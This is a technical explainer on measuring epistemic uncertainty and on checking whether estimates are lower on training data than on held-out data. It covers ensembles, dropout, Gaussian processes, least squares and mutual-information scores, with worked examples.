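# Comparing epistemic uncertainty on training and unseen data as a plausibility test

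## What epistemic uncertainty is and how it is measured

Epistemic uncertainty is the uncertainty that comes from not knowing which model is right. The train–test check is a quick test of whether an estimate behaves like epistemic uncertainty. It checks that the estimate's average is lower over the examples the model learned from than over new examples from the same source, as it should be.

Take an ensemble, which is a group of models that someone trains separately on the same task: say five neural networks, all fitted to the same 50,000 labelled photographs. The spread of their five answers serves as the estimate. Training pushed all five towards the correct label on each of those photographs, so they ought to agree there more than on 10,000 new ones. If they disagree just as much on both, the spread probably reflects something other than missing knowledge, such as random noise from the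 training procedure. (A very large training set can also shrink the difference until 10,000 photographs are too few to reveal it, which is one reason to treat the check as a test of plausibility only.)

### A coin of unknown bias

The standard illustration of the two kinds of uncertainty is a coin whose bias is unknown. Not knowing the bias is epistemic uncertainty, and flipping the coin many times and counting heads removes it. As the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) points out, even a person who knew the bias would remain unsure about the next toss. This remaining randomness is aleatoric uncertainty, which more flips do not reduce. In the version of the example in *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026), someone who has recorded a thousand flips knows the bias far better than someone who has recorded a handful, but the next flip is still just as random.

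If every bias between 0 and 1 is equally plausible at the start, the variance of the plausible biases is 1/12, or about 0.083. Ten flips with five heads reduce it to about 0.019, and a thousand flips with 500 heads reduce it to about 0.00025. The forecast for the next flip is 50% at all three stages, but the later forecasts are based on more knowledge of the coin's bias.

Image classification also involves both kinds of uncertainty. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) shows examples from CIFAR-10H, a dataset of very small pictures, each labelled by about fifty people. The labellers disagreed about certain ships and birds because shrinking the pictures had removed the detail needed to identify them. This uncertainty is aleatoric, since more pictures of the same quality would not restore that detail. Epistemic uncertainty arises where several classifiers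 fit the labelled pictures equally well but disagree on a region of inputs that those pictures hardly cover. A few labels from that region would rule out some of the classifiers.

The line between epistemic uncertainty and randomness depends partly on the model. Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026) note in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* that a die roll is random for anyone who does not track the die's motion in detail. A richer model could make some of that randomness learnable. The common definition in deep learning goes back to Kendall and Gal (2017), who described epistemic uncertainty in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* as what "can be explained away given enough data". Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) dispute this in *Position* and count as epistemic some components that remain even with infinite data.

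### Two formulas

Both of the usual measures start from several models that all remain plausible after training. Call their number $M$. For an input $x$, model $m$ predicts an outcome with mean $\mu_m$ and variance $\sigma_m^2$, and $\bar\mu$ is the average of the means. The variance of the pooled prediction then splits exactly in two:

$$\mathrm{Var}(y\mid x)=\underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(\mu_m-\bar\mu)^2}_{\text{epistemic}}+\underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sigma_m^2}_{\text{aleatoric}}$$

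The first term is the variance of the models' predicted means, and it is zero when those means are all the same. The second is the mean of the models' variances, which is the average noise that would remain if each model were correct. When the models come from exact Bayesian inference, the first term is the posterior variance, which is the variance of the predicted function value over the models still plausible after training. Kendall and Gal used the sum of the two terms for networks that estimate the depth of every pixel in a photograph.

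For the coin, with heads as 1 and tails as 0, the total is 0.25 at every stage. Before the first flip, 0.083 of this is epistemic and 0.167 is aleatoric. After a thousand flips, 0.00025 is epistemic and 0.24975 is aleatoric. The aleatoric term rises although the coin has not changed, because the term is an average over current beliefs. For this reason, Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) argue in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* that an estimate of aleatoric uncertainty cannot be cleanly separated from the learner's state of knowledge.

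For classification the more common measure is the mutual-information score. It uses entropy, $H(p)=-\sum_k p_k\log_2 p_k$, which is 0 bits for a certain outcome and 1 bit for a fair coin. With $p_m$ for the class probabilities from model $m$ and $\bar p$ for their average, the score is

$$I=H(\bar p)-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}H(p_m)$$

or in words, the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions.

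Suppose three models receive the same photograph and return probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 that it shows a cat. These differ from their average of 0.5 by 0.4, 0 and −0.4, so their variance is 0.32/3, or about 0.107. A yes-or-no outcome with probability $p$ has variance $p(1-p)$, which is 0.09, 0.25 and 0.09 for the three models, with a mean of about 0.143. The entropy of the averaged prediction is 1 bit. The individual entropies are 0.469, 1 and 0.469 bits, with an average of 0.646, so the mutual-information score is 0.354 bits. If all three models instead returned 0.5, the average prediction, total variance and total entropy would be the same, but all of the uncertainty would be aleatoric.

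| Quantity | Models at 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 | Models at 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Total variance | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Variance of the means (epistemic) | 0.107 | 0 |
| Mean of the variances (aleatoric) | 0.143 | 0.250 |
| Entropy of the average | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Average entropy (aleatoric) | 0.646 bits | 1 bit |
| Mutual-information score (epistemic) | 0.354 bits | 0 bits |

The 0.354 bits can be read as an excess loss. *Information-theoretic Analysis of Test Data Sensitivity in Uncertainty* (Futami and Iwata, 2023) follows earlier work in defining epistemic uncertainty as the average loss of the best predictor that has only the training data, minus the average loss of a predictor that has the true parameters. If the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer, this difference equals a mutual information. In the cat example, if one of the three models is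 right and each is equally likely to be the one, someone who predicts with their average loses 0.354 bits more per photograph, on average, than someone who knows which model is right.

The size of a single score is harder to interpret. Two models certain of opposite answers yield a full bit, but the score is only about 0.279 bits when every probability between 0 and 1 is equally plausible, which is less than for the three models above. Wimmer and colleagues criticize the score for this, because the second case is the usual picture of complete ignorance and one might expect it to give the maximum. The problem affects a comparison of averages from one estimator on two sets of data less than it would affect a fixed threshold, but it is still a reason to check what drives the score.

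The values also depend on the logarithm base and the variance divisor. With natural logarithms, the same 0.354 bits becomes 0.245. Software that divides by $M-1$ instead of $M$ gives 0.16 for the variance of the means instead of 0.107, so the two parts no longer add up to 0.25. Neither choice affects which of two averages is larger, as long as it is the same for both. A more serious mistake is to compare the models' answers where the formulas require probabilities. The survey *neural uncertainty estimation for alignment* gives the example of a coin that lands heads 51% of the time. Models that must bet on a side will all bet on heads, and their perfect agreement does not reflect the randomness of the coin.

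### Where the plausible models come from

Exact Bayesian inference begins with a prior, a distribution over all settings of the model's parameters before seeing any data. Bayes' theorem reweights each setting by how probable it makes the training labels. The resulting distribution, the posterior, represents the models that are still plausible. The posterior has a closed formula for linear regression with Gaussian noise and for Gaussian processes, a more flexible method based on similarities between inputs. *Hands-on Bayesian Neural Networks* (Jospin, Laga and colleagues, 2020) explains that a neural network's posterior cannot be computed exactly in practice, because normalising it requires an integral over every possible setting of the weights. Practitioners instead draw samples by Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk that visits settings in proportion to their posterior probability, or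 fit a simpler distribution to the posterior, which is called variational inference.

Ensembles are a cruder method. The same training program runs several times with different random seeds, and each run produces a different network, called a member of the ensemble. As Mucsányi and colleagues describe, the seed changes the starting weights, the order of the examples and the random distortions that many programs apply to training images. Some practitioners also give each member its own resampled copy of the training set. The estimate of epistemic uncertainty is ensemble disagreement, the spread of the members' predictions. The computation needed for training grows in proportion to the number of members. Wimmer and colleagues put the typical number at five to ten, which is a small sample of all the networks that might fit the data.

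Dropout needs only one trained network. It switches off a random subset of the network's units at every training step, and engineers ordinarily disable it after training. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on at prediction time, so repeated passes of the same input give different answers, and the spread of those answers substitutes for disagreement between models. Kendall and Gal treat the passes as samples from an approximate posterior. *Exploring the Limits of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification in Low-Shot Settings* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2021) uses a typical setup of 50 passes per prediction and a dropout probability of 0.25.

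A single evidential network needs only one pass, with no sampling, to return the parameters of a distribution over class probabilities, usually a Dirichlet distribution. With two classes this is a Beta distribution with parameters $a$ and $b$, the same family that describes beliefs about the coin. Its mean $a/(a+b)$ is the forecast, and the sum $a+b$ acts roughly like the number of flips observed. Outputs of (1, 1) and (50, 50) both forecast 50%, but their variances are 0.083 and 0.0025. *Deep Evidential Regression* (2019) extends the idea to numerical outcomes. The training labels contain no direct information about how large $a+b$ should be, so its learned value depends heavily on the design of the loss.

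### Training, held-out and out-of-distribution data

The training split is the set of examples used to fit the model's parameters. The held-out split comes from the same source, but its examples played no part in fitting or tuning. A validation set used to choose the learning rate or when to stop training does not qualify, because it has influenced the model. Out-of-distribution data come from a different source, such as photographs of house numbers for a network trained to recognise animals and vehicles.

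Published evaluations of epistemic uncertainty mostly compare held-out data from the training source with data from other sources. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025), for example, trains a model on the image collection CIFAR-10 and tests whether the estimate is higher on other collections than on held-out CIFAR-10 images. The model has trained on neither set. The train–test check instead compares training and held-out examples from the same source, which differ only in whether the model has trained on them. Its result is either the uncertainty gap, which is the mean epistemic uncertainty on the held-out split minus the mean on the training split, or the uncertainty ratio, which is the first mean divided by the second. A held-out mean of 0.06 bits and a training mean of 0.04 bits would give a gap of 0.02 bits and a ratio of 1.5.

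No single paper seems to have introduced the check, which researchers use informally to see whether an estimate makes sense. Perhaps the closest published experiment is by Valdenegro-Toro, who trained image classifiers with several uncertainty methods on between 1 and 5,000 examples per class and measured how well the uncertainty of a prediction distinguished training images from test images. He expected the two groups to become indistinguishable as the training set grew. The separation was strong with few examples and faded steadily as the number increased. However, his scores were the entropy and the maximum probability of the final prediction, so they mixed aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty.

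A similar comparison has been made in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error. *Model-Value Inconsistency as a Signal for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) takes several estimates from one trained agent of how well a game will go from a given position, and measures their spread. The spread was low on training levels and higher on test levels, where it fell as the number of training levels grew. The paper calls the test levels out-of-distribution, but the same generator produces both sets, so by the definitions above the test levels are closer to a held-out split.

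## Why uncertainty should be lower on training inputs

A model is fitted using the labels of the training inputs but not those of held-out inputs. Each label is evidence about the right prediction at its own input, so epistemic uncertainty should be lower there, on average, than at a new input from the same source. Exact formulas give the size of this effect for linear regression and Gaussian processes, and a short identity covers Bayesian models in general. Each derivation depends on conditions, and when one of them does not hold, uncertainty can fail to be lower on the training inputs.

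### Least squares

Linear regression predicts a number $y$ as a weighted sum of the $p$ numbers that describe an input $x$. Suppose the true relation has this form, with random noise of variance $s^2$ added to each label. Least squares picks the $p$ weights that minimise the squared error over the $n$ training examples. Different noise would have led to different weights, so the prediction at $x$ has a variance, which is

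$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat y(x))=s^2h(x),\qquad h(x)=x^\top(X^\top X)^{-1}x,$$

where $X$ is the $n\times p$ matrix of training inputs. The same expression is the posterior variance in Bayesian linear regression when the noise variance is known and the prior is flat, so that no setting of the weights starts out more plausible than another. It is therefore a measure of epistemic uncertainty.

For a training input, statisticians call $h(x)$ the leverage. Take a straight line fitted to three points at $-1$, 0 and 1, which has two parameters, a slope and an intercept. Here $h(x)=1/3+x^2/2$, so the leverages are 5/6, 1/3 and 5/6. They add up to 2, the number of parameters, and this holds for any set of training inputs because

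$$\sum_{i=1}^n h(x_i)=\mathrm{tr}\big(X(X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top\big)=\mathrm{tr}(I_p)=p.$$

The mean variance over the training points is therefore exactly $s^2p/n$. Only the average variance is always lower on the training points, and an individual fresh point can have lower variance than an individual training point. A fresh point at 0.5 has $h=0.46$, less than the 0.83 at the training point 1, while a fresh point at 2 has $h=2.33$, far above the value at any training point.

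The mean over fresh points depends on where the inputs tend to lie. It equals $s^2$ times the trace of $\mathbb{E}[(X^\top X)^{-1}]\,\Sigma$, where $\Sigma$ is the average of $xx^\top$ over the source. If the inputs are Gaussian with mean zero, $\mathbb{E}[(X^\top X)^{-1}]$ is $\Sigma^{-1}/(n-p-1)$, so $\Sigma$ cancels and the mean is $s^2p/(n-p-1)$, however strongly the inputs correlate with each other. This requires $n$ to be larger than $p+1$. The uncertainty ratio is then $n/(n-p-1)$. With $s^2=1$:

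| $n$ | $p$ | Mean variance, training | Mean variance, fresh | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.1000 | 0.1124 | 0.0124 | 1.12 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.5000 | 1.0204 | 0.5204 | 2.04 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.0010000 | 0.0010011 | 0.0000011 | 1.001 |

*From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression* (Rosset and Tibshirani, 2017) proves that, for other inputs, the fresh mean is never below $s^2p/n$. The result requires noise that does not depend on the input, but the true relation need not be linear. It holds because $X^\top X$ varies from one training set to the next, and thin coverage raises its inverse more than good coverage lowers it. If a training set happens to contain few inputs in some direction, the variance in that direction is high, and fresh inputs point that way more often than the training inputs do.

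*Exact minimax risk for linear least squares* (Mourtada, 2019) derives a sharper bound by adding the fresh point to the training set. If the point had $h=g$ before, its leverage afterwards is $\ell=g/(1+g)$. Because it is one of $n+1$ interchangeable training points, the average of $\ell$ is exactly $p/(n+1)$. Since $g=\ell/(1-\ell)$ is convex in $\ell$, the average of $g$ is at least its value at the average $\ell$, $p/(n-p+1)$. With 100 examples, the ratio is therefore at least 1.10 for 10 parameters and 1.96 for 50, whatever the inputs. Gaussian inputs give 1.12 and 2.04, close to these lower bounds.

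The gap is larger when the data source produces a few extreme inputs, because these make the leverages uneven. In a simulation with 100 examples and 50 parameters, Rosset and Tibshirani found the Gaussian formula extremely accurate for Gaussian inputs and very accurate for evenly spread ones. The formula considerably underestimated the gap for heavy-tailed inputs.

The variance in this derivation is a sampling variance, which measures how much the prediction would change if the noise in the labels were different. It equals the posterior variance under a flat prior, but in other models the two can behave differently. Ridge regression keeps the weights small by adding a penalty of $\lambda$ times the sum of their squares. Rosset and Tibshirani simulated it with 300 training examples and 100 input variables. Once $\lambda$ exceeded about 250, the sampling variance was lower on fresh inputs than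 on training inputs, and for very large $\lambda$ the ratio of fresh to training variance approached 0.75. Under a heavy penalty, changing the labels barely changes the predictions, and the change is largest at the training inputs.

The posterior variance does not reverse in this way. Ridge regression corresponds to a Gaussian prior on the weights, a special case of the Gaussian process below, and its posterior variance is $s^2x^\top(X^\top X+\lambda I)^{-1}x$. In the same simulation setting, this variance would be higher on fresh inputs than on training inputs for every $\lambda$. The ratio would be about 1.5 for a very small $\lambda$ and about 1.2 at $\lambda=250$, and would approach 1 as $\lambda$ grows further. In $k$-nearest-neighbours regression, which predicts the average of the $k$ closest training labels, the sampling variance is $s^2/k$ everywhere, so there is no gap. Anyone who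 estimates uncertainty by refitting a model to labels with new noise should check which of the two variances the procedure approximates before treating a failed test as evidence of a fault.

### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process treats the values of an unknown function at any set of inputs as jointly Gaussian, with higher covariance between the values at more similar inputs. Its hyperparameters, such as the distance over which the function tends to change and the noise variance $s^2$, are fixed in what follows.

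Let $u$ be the variance of the function value at $x$ before the model has seen a label there. The label equals the function value plus noise. Combining two independent Gaussian sources of information adds their precisions, which are the reciprocals of their variances, so the new variance is

$$\frac{1}{1/u+1/s^2}=\frac{us^2}{u+s^2}.$$

If $u=0.1$ and the noise variance is $s^2=1$, the variance falls by only 9%, to 0.0909. If $s^2=0.01$ instead, it falls by 91%, to 0.00909. In general, the label divides the variance at its own input by $1+u/s^2$, so it reduces the variance a lot only where the remaining uncertainty is large compared with the noise. Mourtada's step from $g$ to $g/(1+g)$ is the same formula with $u=s^2g$.

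A label also reduces the variance at other inputs. Let $a$ and $b$ be the variances at two inputs $x$ and $z$, and let $c$ be the covariance between their function values. A label at $z$ lowers $a$ by $c^2/(b+s^2)$. *Learning curves for Gaussian process regression* (Sollich and Halees) illustrates this with functions on the interval from 0 to 1, a prior variance of 1, a noise variance of 0.05 and a length scale of 0.1. Each training example makes a dent in the variance, which is about 0.048 at the training input, 0.65 at a distance of 0.1 and 0.98 at a distance of 0.2. With two examples, far from each other and from the ends of the interval, the average variance over the interval is about 0.66, which gives an uncertainty ratio of about 14. With more examples, the dents cover the whole interval. Further labels then mostly average out noise, and the ratio falls towards 1.

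The ordering of the averages follows from exchanging two points. Take $n-1$ training examples and two further inputs $x$ and $z$, with all inputs coming independently from one source. Given the $n-1$ examples, let the variances at $x$ and $z$ be $a$ and $b$ and the covariance be $c$. Now add the label at $z$ to the training set, so that $z$ is a training input and $x$ is a fresh one. Their variances become

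$$\text{fresh: } a-\frac{c^2}{b+s^2},\qquad \text{training: } \frac{bs^2}{b+s^2}.$$

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the covariance to $c^2\le ab$, so the fresh variance is at least $as^2/(b+s^2)$. Because $x$ and $z$ come from the same source, the case with their roles exchanged is equally probable. In that case the fresh variance is at least $bs^2/(a+s^2)$ and the training variance is $as^2/(a+s^2)$. Averaged over both cases, the fresh variance exceeds the training variance by at least

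$$\frac{s^2}{2}(a-b)\left(\frac{1}{b+s^2}-\frac{1}{a+s^2}\right)=\frac{s^2(a-b)^2}{2(a+s^2)(b+s^2)},$$

which cannot be negative. Any of the $n$ training inputs could have been the last one to join, so the result carries over to the average of the whole training split.

Suppose $a$, $b$ and $s^2$ are all 0.1. The training variance is then 0.05. The fresh variance is 0.1 if the two function values are uncorrelated, 0.0875 if their covariance is 0.05, and 0.05 if they are perfectly correlated. With perfect correlation, the gap disappears because the label at $z$ is as useful for $x$ as a label at $x$ would have been. A model that predicts one constant for every input never has a gap. The coin of unknown bias doesn't have one either, since an old flip and a new flip involve the same unknown probability.

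The proof assumes that the noise variance is the same at every input. Without this assumption, uncertainty can be higher on training inputs than on fresh ones. Suppose the function is a line through the origin whose slope has prior variance 1. Inputs are 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the noise variance is 0.01 at 1 but 100 at 2. After one training example, the mean variance of the function value is 1.93 on the training input and 1.21 on a fresh one. A label at 2 gives little information about the slope, so the function value there stays very uncertain. A fresh input may instead be 1, where the same uncertainty about the slope produces only a quarter of the variance.

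The proof makes no use of the labels themselves. As Sollich and Halees point out, the posterior variance of a Gaussian process with fixed hyperparameters depends only on the training inputs. The ordering therefore holds even if the prior is badly wrong. A Gaussian process with an absurd length scale would still pass the train–test check, and a clear failure would usually indicate a programming error or a difference between the two sets of inputs. (Choosing the hyperparameters by their fit to the labels makes the variance depend on the labels after all, and the proof no longer applies.)

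The posterior variance equals the expected squared error of the prediction, excluding noise in the new label, only if the assumed prior and noise model are correct. When they are, the average error also falls steadily as the training set grows, according to the survey *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021).

### Bayesian models in general

Classification models have no such simple formula for the variance, but the mutual-information score obeys an exact identity. Let $W$ be the unknown right model, $Y$ the label to predict at $x$, and $Y'$ another label at the same $x$, such as a second person's label for the same photograph. All quantities below already take the existing training data into account. Before anyone observes $Y'$, the score is $H(Y)-H(Y\mid W)$, where the bar means "given". Afterwards it is, on average, $H(Y\mid Y')-H(Y\mid W,Y')$. If the labels are independent once the right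 model is known, $Y'$ is useless to someone who knows $W$, so $H(Y\mid W,Y')=H(Y\mid W)$. Subtracting leaves

$$\text{score before}-\text{average score after}=H(Y)-H(Y\mid Y')=I(Y;Y').$$

The score thus falls by the information the two labels share, which is never negative. *On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty* (Fellaji, Pennerath and colleagues, 2024) proves this for a new label at any input, not only the input of interest.

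The three models from the cat example, with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, had a score of 0.354 bits. If someone labels the photograph "cat", Bayes' theorem changes the models' probabilities of being right from one third each to 0.6, 0.333 and 0.067. The averaged prediction rises from 0.5 to 0.713, and the score falls to 0.218 bits. The label "not a cat" would lower the averaged prediction to 0.287 and give the same score. With either label, the entropy of the next label falls from 1 bit to 0.864, so two labels of this photograph have 0.136 bits of mutual information, which equals the drop in the score.

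The identity implies that the average score on $n+1$ training inputs is never higher than the average score on fresh inputs for a model trained on only $n$ examples. But the train–test check compares both averages after the same training, and the extra example also reduces the score on fresh inputs. The expected gap is therefore the average information shared by two labels at the same input, minus the average information shared by labels at two independently chosen inputs. This is normally positive, because a label usually gives more information about its own input than about another input chosen at random.

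Average epistemic uncertainty can be higher on training inputs than on unseen ones, even with exact inference and a correct model. Suppose half of all inputs are red and half are blue, and two models are equally plausible. Under one model, 20% of red inputs and no blue inputs have a positive label, and under the other the colours are reversed. After a single training example, the average mutual-information score is 0.101 bits on the training input and 0.096 bits on a fresh one. Two labels for the same colour have about 0.007 bits of mutual information, but labels for different colours have 0.016 bits, because a positive label for one colour rules out positive labels for the other. The posterior variance is the same for both colours, so only the mutual-information score reverses. The effect is small and the example is contrived, but it shows that the general identity does not guarantee lower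 average uncertainty on training inputs, as the Gaussian-process proof does.

The identity also depends on labels being independent once the right model is known. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) gives cases where an observation increases the score. In the simplest, $J$ and $Y$ are two independent fair coin flips, and an observer learns only whether they match. Before the observation, knowing $J$ would not help predict $Y$, so the score is zero. Afterwards, knowing $J$ would reveal $Y$, so the score is one bit.

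In an experiment with two Gaussian processes, Young also found that the score at a point outside the range of the training inputs rose from 0.0115 to 0.0145 nats as the training set grew from 2 to 32 examples. The score measured only uncertainty about which process had generated the data. Knowing the process still left the function unknown, so the labels were dependent given the process. If the unknown "model" also includes the function, the independence assumption holds and more data cannot raise the expected score.

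### Labels that raise the uncertainty

In a Gaussian process, every label lowers the variance at its own input, whatever the label's value. In classification, a surprising label can raise the variance. Suppose the belief about the probability of success at some input is a Beta distribution with parameters 9 and 1, which has mean 0.9 and variance 0.0082. A success changes the parameters to 10 and 1 and lowers the variance to 0.0069. A failure changes them to 9 and 2 and raises the variance to 0.0124.

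| Belief | Mean | Variance | Mutual-information score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(9, 1), before the label | 0.900 | 0.0082 | 0.0609 bits |
| Beta(10, 1), after a success | 0.909 | 0.0069 | 0.0554 bits |
| Beta(9, 2), after a failure | 0.818 | 0.0124 | 0.0600 bits |

A failure raises the variance from 0.0082 to 0.0124. But its predicted probability is only 10%, so the expected variance after the label is $0.9\times0.0069+0.1\times0.0124$, or about 0.0074, which is lower than before. The mutual-information score falls slightly after a failure in this case, but it can rise when the belief is more confident. For Beta(99, 1), a failure raises it from 0.0061 to 0.0066 bits. Fellaji and colleagues hold that more data should ideally never raise epistemic uncertainty, but their theorem proves this for the mutual-information score only on average over the new labels.

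The average also weights the labels by the model's own predictions. If failures actually occurred at 30% of such inputs instead of 10%, the average variance after one label would be about 0.0085, higher than before. The average variance rises whenever the failure rate exceeds about 23.5%. An overconfident model can therefore legitimately become more uncertain on its training inputs, because the labels are evidence against its earlier predictions. Wrong labels can have the same effect. This is why the general result requires a correct model, whereas the Gaussian-process ordering does not. In either case, a single training example with high uncertainty does not indicate a faulty estimate.

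### Why the gap can vanish faster than the uncertainty

A sound estimate can also have a gap too small to detect. In least squares with Gaussian inputs the gap is

$$\frac{s^2p}{n-p-1}-\frac{s^2p}{n}=\frac{s^2p}{n}\cdot\frac{p+1}{n-p-1}.$$

When $n$ is much larger than $p$, the uncertainty is roughly proportional to $1/n$ and the gap to $1/n^2$. For ten parameters, going from 100 to 10,000 examples makes the uncertainty on training points 100 times smaller and the gap about 11,000 times smaller. But if the number of parameters grows in proportion to the number of examples, with $p/n$ fixed at $\gamma < 1$, the ratio of uncertainty on unseen points to uncertainty on training points approaches $1/(1-\gamma)$. With half as many parameters as examples, this ratio is about 2 for a hundred examples or a million.

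The Gaussian-process update has the same property. With $s^2=1$ and a variance of 0.1, the mutual-information score for the next label is 0.069 bits, and a label at the same input lowers it by 0.0060 bits. With a variance of 0.01, the score is about a tenth as large, at 0.0072 bits, but a label lowers it by only 0.00007 bits, a reduction about 85 times smaller. The information that two labels share is roughly proportional to the square of the remaining uncertainty.

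Watanabe (2007), in *Equations of States in Singular Statistical Estimation*, proved a result of this kind for a much wider class of models. The result compares two errors, both of which measure how much worse predictions are than the true distribution, using the negative log probability of the observed data. The Bayes error is the error of the prediction averaged over the posterior. The Gibbs error is the average error of single models drawn from the posterior. If all plausible models agree, the two errors are equal, so the Gibbs error minus the Bayes error reflects disagreement between plausible models and can serve as a measure of epistemic uncertainty.

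In a regular model, where different parameters always give different predictions and the data can pin down each of them, the expected errors for $d$ parameters and large $n$ are approximately:

| | New data | Training data |
|---|---|---|
| Gibbs error | $d/n$ | 0 |
| Bayes error | $d/(2n)$ | $-d/(2n)$ |
| Gibbs minus Bayes | $d/(2n)$ | $d/(2n)$ |

The Bayes error is negative on the training data because the model fits those labels better than the true distribution does. Both errors are $d/n$ higher on new data, so the disagreement is equal on training and new data up to terms smaller than $1/n$. With 10 parameters and 10,000 examples, the error gap is 0.001, while the disagreement is about 0.0005 on both kinds of data. Least squares gives the same figure, because the disagreement is approximately the posterior variance divided by $2s^2$. A model can therefore have a clear gap in loss between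 training and new data but almost no gap in epistemic uncertainty.

Watanabe also proved the equality for singular models, such as layered neural networks, in which many parameter settings give the same predictions. For these models the disagreement generally differs from $d/(2n)$, but to this order it is still the same on training and unseen data. *Equations of States in Statistical Learning for a Nonparametrizable and Regular Case* (Watanabe, 2009) extends the equations to models that do not contain the true distribution, provided that a single best parameter setting exists, so a wrong model does not necessarily make the disagreement differ between training and unseen data.

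Futami and Iwata reach a compatible conclusion with a different argument. For models such as linear and logistic regression, they show that the information a test label shares with any one training label, given all the other training labels, shrinks faster than $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of training examples. When $N$ is large, a single label therefore adds very little to what the rest of the training set already implies. Their upper bound on the epistemic uncertainty shrinks more slowly, in proportion to $1/N$.

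These limits keep the model fixed while the training set grows. They work well for a model with ten weights and 10,000 training examples, but they do not cover a network with more parameters than training examples. The least-squares formula $n/(n-p-1)$ does not apply to such a network either.

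## How common estimators behave on their own training points

The previous derivations concern exact posteriors. The substitutes commonly used with neural networks get their spread from random starting weights, resampled data, switched-off units or a learned output. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), a study of networks that replace engineering simulations, points out that neither ensembles nor Monte Carlo dropout explicitly compares an input with the training inputs. Whether their spread is lower on training inputs therefore depends on how training affects the predictions, which varies by method.

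### Ensembles that fit every training label

If every member of an ensemble fits every training label exactly (interpolation), their disagreement on the training inputs is zero. Their predictions on other inputs can still depend on the random starting weights.

Suppose each member of an ensemble predicts $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$ and is trained on a single example with input (1, 0) and label 3. Gradient descent on the squared error changes the weights only along the training input, so it moves $w_1$ to 3 and leaves $w_2$ at its starting value. Two members that started with $w_2=0.5$ and $w_2=-0.2$ both predict 3 at (1, 0), but they predict 0.5 and −0.2 at (0, 1). Both predict 6 at (2, 0), so members can also agree exactly on an unseen input.

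Young proves the general version for linear models with more weights than training examples and labels without noise. If the starting weights are independent Gaussians with mean zero and standard deviation $a$, the variance of the members' predictions at $x$ is

$$a^2\lVert Px\rVert^2,$$

where $Px$ is the part of $x$ outside the span of the training inputs, that is, the part that no weighted sum of them can reproduce. For a training input this part is zero. With $d$ weights, $n$ examples and fresh inputs from a standard Gaussian distribution, the average of $\lVert Px\rVert^2$ is $d-n$.

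Young tested the formula with 60 weights and 20 examples. With these sizes, the mean variance on such fresh inputs is $40a^2$. Each ensemble had 256 members, each trained for 6,000 steps of gradient descent. The experiment covered eleven values of $a$ between about 0.03 and 10, with ten repeats. At an input outside the span, the measured variance differed from the formula's value by a median of 1.9%.

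The correct epistemic uncertainty does not depend on $a$. It depends on which weights were plausible before training. If the prior for each weight is a Gaussian with mean zero and variance $\tau^2$, the exact posterior variance is $\tau^2\lVert Px\rVert^2$. For $\tau=1$ this gives:

| $a$ | Ensemble, training | Ensemble, fresh | Exact posterior, training | Exact posterior, fresh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
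| 0.1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 40 |
| 1 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| 10 | 0 | 4,000 | 0 | 40 |

All three ensembles pass the train–test check, although the first underestimates the uncertainty by a factor of 100 and the third overestimates it by the same factor. The ratio is infinite in every row, so it cannot distinguish them. The ensemble would pass even if the true weights were known in advance, leaving no epistemic uncertainty.

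A pass is still informative about the ordering of inputs. The ensemble variance and the posterior variance contain the same factor $\lVert Px\rVert^2$, so in this model they rank inputs identically. If $a$ equals $\tau$, the two variances are also equal, and the members are samples from the posterior. However, practitioners usually choose the starting scale to make training work well, not to express a prior.

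Label noise adds another error. Suppose the labels in Young's setting had noise of variance 1, with $\tau=1$. The exact posterior variance would then average about 0.98 on training inputs and 40.5 on fresh ones, a ratio of about 41. An ensemble that fits the noisy labels exactly would still have zero disagreement on the training inputs, because all its members reproduce the same noise, so its ratio would be infinite.

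A failure is easier to interpret than a pass here. If disagreement on training inputs is zero, it cannot exceed disagreement on held-out inputs. A failure therefore means that the members do not fit the training labels, that some randomness such as dropout is still active at evaluation, or that the held-out inputs add nothing new, as when they duplicate training inputs.

### Ensembles whose members converge

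Disagreement can also vanish on fresh inputs if training leads every member to the same prediction everywhere. This can happen when models train on an endless stream of new examples instead of repeating a fixed set. Young proves that if a single prediction minimises the average loss and every member converges to it, disagreement falls to zero regardless of the true epistemic uncertainty.

In Young's experiment, a fair hidden coin set the probability of a positive label to either 0.1 or 0.9, and the data contained no information about the coin, so the true epistemic uncertainty was 0.368 nats. An ensemble member that always predicts 0.9 has an average loss of 1.204 nats, while one that always predicts 0.5 has a loss of 0.693. Training therefore pushes every member towards 0.5. Ensembles of eight small networks had a mutual-information score of 0.231 nats after ten training steps, when their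 starting weights still made them differ. After 30,000 steps the score was 0.00035 nats, about a thousand times too low. In an ensemble of true posterior samples, half the members would predict 0.1 and half 0.9, and the score would be correct.

The train–test check could not detect this fault. Every training batch consisted of new tasks, so past training examples were no different from fresh ones, and both splits would score close to zero. A sound estimate can also score close to zero on both splits if the training set is very large, so the check cannot distinguish the two cases.

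The comparison can still show whether the remaining disagreement responds to training. If several independently trained ensembles score 0.0002 nats on the training split and 0.0004 on the held-out split, this indicates that fitting a label brings the members closer together at its input, but not that 0.0004 is the right level. The difference in loss between new and training data gives a rough check on the level, since disagreement is about half that difference in the regular models that Watanabe analysed. Near-zero disagreement alongside a large difference in loss would suggest that the members make the same mistakes. In Young's experiment there would be no difference in loss either.

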